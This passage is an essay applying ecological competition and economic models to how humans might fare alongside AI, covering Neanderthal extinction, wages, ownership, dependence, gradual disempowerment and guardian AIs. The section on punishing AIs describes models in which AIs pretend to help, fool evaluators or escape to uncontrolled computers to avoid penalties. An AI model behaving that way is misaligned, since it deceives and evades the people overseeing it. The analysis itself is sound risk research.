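Competitive exclusion is the extreme case, in which one population disappears because another uses the resources both need. Georgy Gause, a biologist in Moscow, published the classic experiments in 1934. He grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that eats bacteria. Each did well alone, but when they shared a tube, one died out within weeks. The losing species did survive alongside a third species, which fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube.

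### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations for this kind of competition in the 1920s. Nothing in them requires the competitors to be alive, and *Resource competition and technological diversity* describes how researchers use them for rival technologies. For two populations, they are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + b₁₂N₂)/M₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + b₂₁N₁)/M₂]

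N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the populations and t is time, so dN₁/dt is the rate at which population 1 grows. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. M₁ and M₂ are the carrying capacities, the number of members of each population that the environment can support when the other is absent. Each member of population 2 uses up b₁₂ of the places available to population 1, and each member of population 1 uses up b₂₁ of the places available to population 2.

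Suppose population 2 has reached its carrying capacity and only a few members of population 1 remain. Population 2 then takes up b₁₂M₂ of population 1's places. Population 1 can recover if this leaves some places free, which means

b₁₂M₂ < M₁

In the same way, population 2 can recover from near-extinction if b₂₁M₁ < M₂. When both conditions hold, each population grows whenever it becomes rare, so both survive. They stop changing when the expressions in square brackets are zero, and solving those two equations gives

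N₁ = (M₁ − b₁₂M₂)/(1 − b₁₂b₂₁)

N₂ = (M₂ − b₂₁M₁)/(1 − b₁₂b₂₁)

If only one population can recover from being rare, it eliminates the other. If neither can, the one that starts with a big enough advantage in numbers eliminates the other.

Suppose two competing populations have carrying capacities of 100 and 1,000, and each member of the smaller population takes up half a place in the larger one's capacity. The outcome then depends on how much of the smaller one's capacity each member of the larger population takes up.

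| Places lost to each member of the larger population | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 950 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 974 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 995 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |

The smaller population disappears once each member of the larger one takes up 0.1 of a place. It also disappears if each member still takes up 0.05 of a place but the larger population's carrying capacity doubles to 2,000, because there are then too many competitors. An AI industry that uses few resources per copy could therefore still crowd people out if it grew large enough.

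Intelligence affects the outcome of these equations only by changing the numbers in them. A clever population might raise its carrying capacity by inventing irrigation. It might take more of a food that both populations eat, or find a new food and leave the old one to its rival. Other traits can change these numbers too. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in most of England partly because they digest acorns better and carry a virus that kills red squirrels.

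### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals, whose brains were about as big as ours, are the best-known case of a highly intelligent species disappearing after another one arrived. Modern humans reached Europe about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals there were gone within about 5,000 years, according to Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). Banks, d'Errico and colleagues found in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008) that the two species exploited similar niches, so they probably competed for much of the same food.

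Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*. In their model, a higher level of culture, such as better tools, raises a population's carrying capacity, and a larger population is more likely to come up with improvements. A small group of modern humans with an advanced culture could therefore replace a larger Neanderthal population, even if the two species were equally intelligent. This is more likely if populations grow faster than culture changes, because a small group tends to lose skills, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania. The modern humans had to become numerous before they lost theirs.

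Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, simplified the model by giving each species just two possible carrying capacities. A species has the higher one if enough of its members have a useful skill, such as making tiny stone blades. Suppose the capacities are 100 and 400 for both species, and each member of one costs the other b places. If one species has the skill and the other doesn't, the condition for coexistence is

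400b < 100

When b is above 0.25, the unskilled species disappears unless it learns the skill in time. The two species can be identical in every other way, including how easily they learn, and chance may determine which of them becomes skilled.

These models show that replacement did not require a difference in intelligence, but they don't rule one out. Wakano and colleagues report that most archaeologists think modern humans had the more advanced culture, perhaps because of better cognitive abilities, while others see no substantial gap in the archaeological record.

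*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving through the changing climate of the last ice age. Abrupt climate swings mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not drive the extinction as a whole. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. It does not show whether they were better because of intelligence or because of something else, such as needles for sewing warm clothes or larger networks of people who shared information about herds.

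In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann said the simulations "show clearly" that this was the first major extinction our species caused. That claim is too confident, because other models produce extinction without any competition.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers and left modern humans out. Estimates of the total Neanderthal population run from 5,000 to 70,000. Inbreeding alone was unlikely to wipe out populations of that size. Allee effects, which are the difficulties animals have when there are few of them, did much more. A small band, for example, has trouble finding mates and people to help on a hunt. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

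p × N/(N + A)

where p is the share without any Allee effect, N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. With p at one in three, women have a child every three years on average. For a population of 1,000, raising A to 301 lengthened the gap to about four years, and the population died out in all ten simulations of 10,000 years. Gaps between births among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so four years is not at all unusual.

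Small population size alone does not easily explain the extinction, because Neanderthals had been few in number for hundreds of thousands of years and then vanished soon after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another, which made the problems of small populations worse. This is plausible, but it would make modern humans an important part of the cause. For the gorilla argument, it hardly matters whether modern humans took the Neanderthals' food or kept them from finding mates.

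Recent DNA evidence further weakens the case for inbreeding. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France. It reports no sign of the mating between close relatives found earlier in Siberian Neanderthals, and no build-up of harmful mutations over time. These Neanderthals seem to have lived in larger or better-connected groups, which also makes isolation a less likely explanation, at least in this region.

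Two other models explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without giving modern humans any inherent advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) describes bands of both species competing on equal terms until chance eliminates one species. A steady supply of migrants from Africa makes modern humans more likely to survive. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) describes small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal populations and having children with them, without any competition. If newcomers make up 0.5% of each 25-year generation, only about 2% of the population's ancestry would be Neanderthal after 20,000 years.

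Population size again played a large role in simulations reported in November 2026. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a study in which climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) reports that a study led by the University of Cantabria concluded that the expansion of modern humans contributed to the extinction and that links between groups helped them survive environmental change.

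The evidence suggests that modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, but it leaves open whether greater intelligence played a part. This is partly bad news for people facing AI, because a newcomer might displace them without being more intelligent. AI also wouldn't lose skills while its numbers were small, whereas the newcomers in Gilpin and colleagues' model could.

A later case, between two groups of our own species, is more encouraging. When farmers spread across Europe from about 8,500 years ago, hunter-gatherers lived near them for a long time. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025) used ancient DNA to estimate that the farmers' population was about five times as large and that the competition coefficient was about 0.2, as if the two groups shared a fifth of their resources. If their carrying capacities had the same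 five-to-one ratio, the hunter-gatherers were on the edge of exclusion, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Many of their descendants were able to join farming communities because they could learn to farm and marry farmers.

Unlike Neanderthals, people today can also limit their competitor's growth, by deciding how many data centres to allow. In the earlier example, when each member of the larger population takes up 0.05 of a place that the smaller one could use, the smaller population survives as long as the larger one's carrying capacity stays below 2,000. A legal cap on the land or electricity that AI may use would work the same way, if governments could agree on it and enforce it.

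### Comparative advantage

The Lotka–Volterra equations leave out trade. Red squirrels cannot work for grey squirrels in exchange for food, but people can offer their labour to an AI or its owner. Economists since David Ricardo in 1817 have argued that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of code or 100 units of care in an hour, while a person can produce one unit of code or four of care. The AI is much better at both. But the AI gives up one unit of code for each unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only a quarter of a unit. The person therefore has a *comparative advantage* in care.

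Both are better off if they trade two units of care for one unit of code. The person spends an hour providing four units of care and swaps them for two units of code, twice as much as the person could have written in that time. The AI gives up two units of code for that care, instead of the four it would have given up to provide the care itself.

This result is correct, but it does not show that the person can earn a living. If anyone can rent the AI for $1 an hour, 100 units of care cost one cent each, and nobody would pay the person more than four cents for an hour's work. The person still has a comparative advantage in care and gains from trade, but can't live on four cents an hour.

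The number of horses and mules in the United States similarly fell from around 26 million in the 1910s to about three million in 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, and there must have been some job in which their disadvantage against tractors was smallest, but most horses' work was worth less than the cost of feeding them.

The economics blogger Noah Smith gave the best-known optimistic reply in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that computing power will always be limited, so using an AI for one job means not using it for another. If AI becomes extremely valuable in science, for example, people will not want to use it for jobs that humans can do. In the example, the person's wage can be up to 4% of the price of an hour of AI, or $40 if that hour costs $1,000.

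The disagreement is largely about what an hour of AI will cost. Competition tends to push the price of anything down towards the cost of making more of it. If companies can keep building chips and power stations cheaply, an hour of AI will not stay at $1,000 for long, however useful it is. Smith's argument is strongest while chips are scarce and the things people buy are plentiful.

The argument fails if people also need the scarce input. Suppose energy is the only thing that limits AI, and an hour of AI uses one kilowatt-hour. The person's hour of care replaces 4% of an hour of AI, so it is worth at most 0.04 kilowatt-hours. Ten hours of work therefore buys at most 0.4 kilowatt-hours, but a day's food contains about 2.3 and takes more than that to grow. A higher energy price would raise the person's wage in dollars but would not help, because food would become more expensive too. Smith accepts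 that AI might outbid people for energy and suggests that governments could limit how much of it data centres use.

### The debate about wages

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a similar result for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, the economy automates all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, and people may keep some of the remaining jobs. Their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them, which is the 4% in the example. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero, mainly because the rest of the economy grows so much.

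A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income, so this result does not imply that workers become poor. Whether they do depends on how much computing power it would take to replace their work and whether the things they need get cheaper.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) treats full automation by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can, as only one possibility. The paper ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines gradually master harder ones. Wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks that people can do and automation is slow enough. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than companies invest in the machines and buildings needed to employ them.

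AI agents can now write computer-checked proofs and finish a day's programming, so it looks less likely than it did in 2024 that people will always have harder tasks to move on to. But some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for decades, and people still pay to watch grandmasters. Parents may also prefer human nursery teachers. These jobs can't replace every other source of income, however, because they depend on customers with money to spend.

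Matthew Barnett, who then worked at the research group Epoch AI, made the most pessimistic argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AI could multiply the supply of labour much faster than anyone can add land or other fixed resources, and extra labour is worth less when each worker has less to work with. Suppose labour of all kinds receives 70% of income and landowners the other 30%, and these shares stay the same as the economy grows. If AI raises the supply of labour a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, the wage for a given amount of work changes by a factor of

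1000^(−0.3) ≈ 0.13

That is a fall of about seven-eighths, so technology would have to become about eight times as productive to keep wages where they were. It might well do so, since a thousandfold increase in labour would include many more researchers. Barnett's argument therefore shows that wages could fall below what people need to live, but whether they do depends on whether the AIs' inventions raise productivity enough to offset the effect of their numbers on wages.

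A common answer to all these models is that people could ignore AI and keep trading with each other as they do now, with a barber cutting a baker's hair in return for bread. This guarantees people a minimum income only if they still have fields, ovens and somewhere to live. If AI companies can outbid them for land, they will have nowhere to carry on this trade.

The Bengal famine of 1943 shows that people who have only their labour to sell can become unable to afford food. The price of rice rose far more than rural wages, and two to three million people died. Farm labourers and fishermen were among the worst affected, while peasants who grew their own rice were much less likely to become destitute. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply had fallen only slightly, although other researchers think the shortage was worse.

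### Land and capital

Landowners gain in Barnett's example. When labour increases a thousandfold, total output rises about 126 times, and rents rise by the same factor because landowners still receive 30% of output. A family that once earned 99% of its income from wages and 1% from land would end up about 38% richer, even though its wages had fallen by seven-eighths. Shares in companies that own computers could protect people in much the same way, so people who own enough of what AI needs do not have to compete with it by working.

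But the poorer half of the world's adults hold only about 2% of its wealth, the World Inequality Report 2022 estimated. They would depend on governments to tax and redistribute the gains, or on owners to be generous. As long as AI systems remain people's property, the conflict over resources may resemble the spread of cattle, which displaced wild animals from much of their land while the ranchers who owned the cattle did well. The people in danger would be those who own neither land nor AI.

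Ownership also protects people only if the law keeps recognising it. In 1887 the US Congress began to divide Native American reservations into private plots and open the "surplus" to settlers. Native Americans held about 138 million acres that year and about 48 million by 1934. They lost much of this land without a war, through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud.

The Osage of Oklahoma did better at first because they kept the mineral rights under their land as a tribe. By the 1920s oil had made them some of the richest people in the world. Congress then required many of them to have guardians, usually local white men, who controlled their money and often stole it. Dozens of Osage were murdered, some by people trying to inherit their share of the oil income. Yet the Osage still own the minerals. Their property brought them much more than their labour would have, but it also made them a target,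 and they had little control over the courts that were supposed to protect them.

People could lose influence even if nobody broke the law. Suppose the general public owns 90% of all wealth and spends most of its returns, so its wealth grows by 5% a year. AI companies own the other 10%, reinvest nearly everything and grow by 20% a year. After 20 years the public is more than two and a half times as rich as before, but its share of wealth has dropped to 38%. People might live very comfortably, but if the price of land and energy had risen with the companies' wealth, the public could buy less of both than before. The companies would also have more money than the public to spend on lawyers and election campaigns.

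## Whether dependence on humans protects them

Even AI companies rich enough to outbid everyone else for land and energy would need some people, at least until machines could build and repair each other. Butler expected this need to make machines treat people kindly, as farmers look after the sheep they depend on. The protection would last only until machines could reproduce on their own. Butler suspected that people would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", but he thought it was a long way off.

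Farm animals are a less comforting example than Butler supposed. People depend on chickens for much of their meat, so chickens are in no danger of extinction, but farmers kill more than 70 billion of them a year, most at about six weeks old. Plantation owners in the American South could not have grown their cotton without the people they enslaved, but still whipped and sold them. Dependence would give an AI a reason to keep some people alive and working, but the AI might need far fewer than eight billion and might not treat them well.

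### Help that benefits every AI

In a mutualism, two populations benefit from each other. People and AI arguably have such a relation already, since people supply AI with chips and electricity, and AI writes software for people. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) models this kind of relation and predicts that people and AI can coexist under a wider range of conditions if they help each other more. In a simplified version of the model, more help in either direction never leaves either side worse off.

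In that model, the amount of help is fixed, but competition among AIs could reduce it. Suppose lineage A spends 10% of its resources on helping people and lineage B spends nothing. A's help makes people richer and they build more data centres, so every lineage can run 15% more copies. Each copy of A leaves 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 copies in the next generation, and each copy of B leaves 1.15. Both lineages grow, but the ratio of A to B falls by 10% every generation. If they start out equally common, there are about eight copies of B for every copy of A after 20 generations.

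So help can die out even when every AI would be better off if they all helped. Help can survive only if people give the helpful lineage something its rivals do not get.

### Helping people as insurance

People can repair AI systems. Copies of an AI model share software, data centres and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they can all fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, and technicians had to fix many by hand. Lo and Zhao model what happens if whole AI lineages suffer failures like this and people choose which copies to restore.

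Each generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In a normal cycle, a copy can spend everything it earns on making more copies, or spend a fraction c on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned. With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage, and only restored copies survive. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and h is its capacity to do this as a fraction of people's capacity.

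If people offer no other reward, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one whose share of aligned copies is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s is above 1/2. A negative result means no copies are aligned, and a result above 1 means all copies are aligned. The first term is the value of helping people as insurance against failures. The second subtracts the protection a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore the wrong copies or because the lineage restores itself.

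Suppose p is 0.02, so a failure happens once every 50 cycles on average, and c is 0.1. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the second term is zero and the aligned share is 0.02/0.1, or 20%. The table shows why a mixture does best. It follows lineages through 49 normal cycles and one failure. Their sizes are scaled so that a lineage that never helped would reach 100 before the failure.

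| Aligned share | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 78 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. The one that always helps survives intact, but by then it has fallen far behind.

An AI can depend heavily on people and still gain nothing by helping them. If people judge copies correctly only 90% of the time, the aligned share drops from 20% to about 8%, because some self-directed copies get repairs without helping people. Below about 85.5% accuracy, the aligned share is zero. A lineage's ability to restore itself also reduces the aligned share. Even with perfect targeting, the share is zero once this ability exceeds about 20% of people's capacity for restoration, and at 90% accuracy the threshold falls to about 6%.

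The 20% figure also assumes that copies choose independently. Copies of one model often behave alike, and Lo and Zhao show that if they all act the same way in each cycle, a lineage ends up either fully aligned or not aligned at all. With perfect targeting in this example, the lineage ends up fully aligned if its self-restoration is below about 0.6% of people's capacity, and otherwise it never helps. If it cannot restore itself, people must judge correctly at least 99.4% of the time for it to end up aligned.

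Rewards in normal times matter even more. Suppose people judge with 90% accuracy and give the copies they consider aligned a bonus worth 12.5% of normal earnings. Aligned copies get the bonus 90% of the time and self-directed ones 10% of the time, so alignment raises average earnings by 80% of the bonus, or 10% of normal earnings. This covers the whole cost of helping, so selection favours full alignment. Customers pay AI companies every day and repair failed systems only occasionally, so payment is probably the stronger incentive. But it depends on how well customers judge, and AIs can gain by fooling them, as in Harris's model.

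People may also find it hard to withhold repairs from AIs that have behaved badly. After the CrowdStrike failure, hospitals and airlines needed their computers back whatever those computers had done before. If people depend heavily on an AI, they may have to restore it however it has behaved, which pushes s towards 1/2. When s reaches 1/2, an AI in the model gains no advantage from helping people. So people's dependence on AI can remove the protection they get from AI's dependence on them.

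### How the protection can disappear

Selection can also favour AIs that learn to do without people. In the example with perfect targeting, a fifth of the copies spend a tenth of their resources on people, so the lineage gives up 2% of its resources in normal times. If spending that 2% on its own backups instead would restore more copies, a lineage that switched would grow faster. The aligned share would then fall from 20% to zero all at once.

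AI can become less dependent on people without gaining any new ability. Suppose people can carry out only a fixed number of repairs, and an AI lineage can restore 2% as many copies as people can. If the AI population grows elevenfold and the lineage's repair capacity grows with it, that capacity rises to 22% of people's, which is enough to remove the incentive to help. This applies to repairs that take a technician's time, but not to a software patch that fixes every copy at once.

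The protection also depends on people checking which AIs have been helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit, each person does best by leaving the work to others. If careful people always judge correctly and everyone else picks at random, more than 71% of people in the example must be careful before selection favours any alignment.

In Lo and Zhao's model, carefulness is an inherited trait, and careless people leave more offspring because they avoid the effort of being careful. This poorly describes how people would respond to AI over a few decades. But people are tempted to leave the work to others whether or not carefulness is inherited, and societies often solve this problem by paying specialists. Few diners inspect a restaurant's kitchen, because a health inspector does it for all of them. Governments could test AI systems in a similar way, but this would affect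 which AIs spread only if buyers or regulators acted on the results.

### Whether there is enough help

A lineage that helps people some of the time may still do them more harm than good. In the model, aligned copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more common. If AI's influence has no limit and one aligned copy does as much good as one self-directed copy does harm, at least half the copies must be aligned for people to survive alongside an AI population that can outgrow them. A share of 20% would be enough only if an aligned copy did more than four times as much good as a self-directed one did harm.

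Lo and Zhao assume these effects instead of deriving them from how people get food and income. A self-directed AI that used few resources might hardly affect anyone. They tried 400,000 random combinations of values for factors such as how much the helper gives up and the accuracy of targeting, with no self-restoration. The aligned share was large enough in only 2.4% of the combinations, or 36.4% when they added rewards worth 20% of an AI's normal earnings. These figures are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows how likely each combination is or how often a whole lineage fails.

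In the model, complete dependence does protect people from extinction. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population carries out fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI. The harm then lessens and people recover, although the decline before the recovery could be terrible.

A self-sufficient AI population isn't limited in this way, and the outcome can then depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started from identical conditions and differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. Early failures helped people by holding back AI while the human population built up its capacity for repairs.

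### Punishing AIs that do not help

Besides repairing AIs, people still largely decide which ones to run, so they could, for example, give less computing power to AIs they judge to be self-directed. But an AI can avoid this penalty by pretending to help or by escaping to computers that people do not control. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%, while evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. The table gives each type's growth, where 1 is the growth of a self-directed AI without any penalty.

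| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful AIs do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A milder penalty is too small to offset what AIs lose by helping. A more severe one harms helpful AIs that evaluators misjudge, while the pretenders avoid it. If the evaluators' error rate were 5% instead of 10%, even a penalty of 100% would favour helpful AIs.

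Good behaviour that people establish through penalties may not last once the penalties end. Suppose people then repair all AIs equally, and helping puts an AI at a 5% disadvantage in each cycle. After 50 cycles, roughly one human generation, the ratio of AIs that always help to AIs that never do has typically fallen by a factor of 13. If people instead keep choosing which AIs to repair, the decline can be slow enough to mislead them. In simulations of three such cases, the share of aligned AIs still averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although it was heading for between 20% and 48%. A few good decades would therefore be weak evidence that AI no longer needed controlling.

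This erosion happens only if control ends, and Lo and Zhao describe one way control could end without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose people who keep the skills to manage without AI have 30% fewer children in normal times, but are the only ones to have any when AI breaks down. If the chance of a breakdown is 10% per generation, selection favours a third of people keeping those skills. If it is 1%, selection favours only about 3% doing so. A real breakdown would hardly be so drastic, but a company deciding whether to keep staff who can work without AI faces a similar trade-off. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people will be able to switch it off and manage without it.

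### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control in this way without any AI breaking the rules. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also serve people because they could not function without human work, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that now gives companies a reason to serve them.

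States need people as taxpayers and soldiers. Governments funded mainly by oil can often ignore their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded mainly by taxes on AI to be similar. Soldiers can also refuse orders, a check on power that an army of obedient machines would remove. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

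Harmful ideas also depend on people to spread them. The Shakers, an American religious group that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful, because they depended entirely on converts for new members. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this kind of limit could disappear once AIs can write, spread and respond to ideas. A belief might then keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who held it.

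Using one institution to protect people from another may only move the problem. For example, if governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, people no longer need jobs, but they depend on a state that does not need them.

In this account, ministers still sign laws, owners can still dismiss their AI managers, and each AI may do exactly what its owner asks. But people lose the ability to change the overall direction, because a company or country that goes back to human labour falls behind its rivals. No AI necessarily gains the control that people lose, so possibly nobody would be in control.

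Pensioners are a problem for this argument. Most of them do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway also remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the votes count because officials and soldiers respect the result, and that nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Still, these cases suggest established institutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people run those institutions.

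In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance. People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing power to AI could start a political movement long before anyone had lost much. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

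Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is surely right that many people would resist anyway, but its success depends on their bargaining power. A strike does little harm to an employer who can quickly replace the strikers with software. Movements to limit AI are therefore more likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people.

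### Merging with AI

People might instead become so closely tied to AI that it would make little sense to ask which side is in charge. Butler came close to this idea in an 1865 essay reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, two years after calling for the destruction of all machines. He described tools as extra limbs, which had turned the human being into a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that a person and an AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole. Complex cells began this way, when one microbe came to live inside another and the two started reproducing together. If the law required every child to receive a device with a copy of its parents' AI, shaped by years of use, person-AI pairs would differ, reproduce and pass on their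 traits. Natural selection could then act on the pairs.

Rainey reports an experiment in which selection on groups kept a faster-growing type from taking over. Researchers grew mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells, and the green ones grew faster. Every two days they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even split and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the mixtures still contained both colours. When the researchers chose the 30 at random instead, green took over in every mixture.

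A weaker partner can therefore survive if selection acts on the partnership. That is encouraging for people who would lose to AI in direct competition, but the bacteria depended on researchers to choose the even mixtures. People would need an institution to do the same, and Rainey worries that a government or religious group could use its control over what children inherit for its own ends.

Even a successful merger might leave people in charge of very little. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey points out that the two microbes did not share control equally. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner who started the merger ends up in command, so people could end up in the mitochondria's position. Almost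 every human cell still contains mitochondria about two billion years after the merger, so the cell's dependence on them has protected them very well, but it has not given them control.

A merger through children would be very slow. If people who deferred to their AI had 10% more children than others, their share of the population would take about 23 generations, or 600 years, to rise from 50% to 90%. AI and the laws about it would change many times before then. A press release from idw, a German science news service, likewise presents the outcome as depending more on governments and institutions than on technology.

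Rainey's example of a business could happen much sooner. Businesses compete but rarely produce copies of themselves. If an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, somebody could copy it to another city, where it would recruit staff and run a very similar company. Competition would favour the AIs whose companies multiplied fastest, and those companies would probably keep the employees who followed instructions best. The AI would control much of what the staff did at work. But unlike mitochondria, the staff could leave if they had somewhere else to earn a living, and the owners could replace the AI if anyone still knew how to run the business without it.

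## Using AI against AI, and the alternatives

People who can no longer run their hospitals or power grids without AI may still be able to set one AI against another. The reasoning behind this strategy is:

1. To stop a dangerous AI, somebody has to outwit it.
2. People cannot outwit an AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
3. Another AI can.
4. So people will be safe if the abler AI is on their side.

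Supporters of using AI against AI can accept most of the gorilla argument, including its premise that AI will be more intelligent than humans. They reject premise 4, that AI will relate to humans as humans relate to other species, because gorillas had no ally as intelligent as the people who began to clear their forests. Some mountain gorillas now have such allies in rangers, who can outwit poachers.

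But people don't always need to outwit a dangerous AI. A circuit breaker works without any contest of intelligence, and the people who beat the chess engine Leela after starting with an extra rook did it by keeping the game simple. Using AI against AI matters most where switches and limits fail.

### Police, rivals, services and guard dogs

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, summed up the idea to TIME in January 2024 as "my good AI against your bad AI". He argued that if somebody builds an AI that behaves badly, smarter and better ones will take it down, much as police and armies deal with violent people. He wants companies to publish their models so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind. He still held this view in June 2026, after the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's strongest models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos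 bans* (2026) reports that he compared the move to banning the printing press.

A published model reaches good and bad actors on the same day, so the bad ones will trail only if they have less computing power or fewer skilled people, which is usually the case. TIME's interviewer raised a different problem, that police have a monopoly on force but nobody would have one with open AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons. But American police solve only a little over half of murders. A country can tolerate that rate because few murderers kill more than one or two people, but it could not tolerate it against an AI able to kill millions.

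The science fiction writer David Brin would rather have many AIs of roughly equal strength than one superior police force. In his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only competition with other powerful people has ever restrained the powerful, as when lawyers oppose each other in court. People are too slow to catch an AI that cheats, so he would have other AIs do it. Each advanced AI would have a registered identity tied to specific hardware, and it could earn extra memory or processing power by reporting others that misbehave. People and AIs would refuse to do business with unregistered AIs. Brin (2023) agrees on his blog that this kind of competition needs rules and referees.

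Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that superintelligence has to be an agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each built for a particular job. Some services develop new ones, so the collection as a whole can become as capable as any single mind. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler explained that agents would exist, but only as products among many others. A hospital might use one service to read scans and another to schedule operations, and neither would need a goal that outlasted the task. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, also prefers tools to agents, but he does not expect companies to stop at tools unless the law makes them. He wants governments to prevent anyone from combining great autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

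*Drexler on AI Risk* objects that if everyone could use such services, protective systems would have to watch for misuse everywhere. It argues that these systems would eventually have to make decisions on their own, which would turn them into the general AI that Drexler hoped to do without. This is less of a problem for familiar threats. Banks already use software that blocks a stolen card within a second without asking anyone, and it has no general intelligence. A system that guards against threats nobody has thought of would need much more freedom to act.

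Boudry expects people to need docile, domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones. Similarly, shepherds have used dogs, which descend from wolves, to protect sheep from wolves for thousands of years. The dogs protect the sheep largely because shepherds raise them among sheep as puppies, but a young guard dog still occasionally kills a lamb.

### Trusting the guardian

An AI that can defeat a dangerous AI could also do great harm itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous AI will appear, and a trustworthy guardian would stop it nine times out of ten. If the chance that the guardian itself is dangerous is u, the total risk with a guardian is

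u + (1 − u) × 0.02

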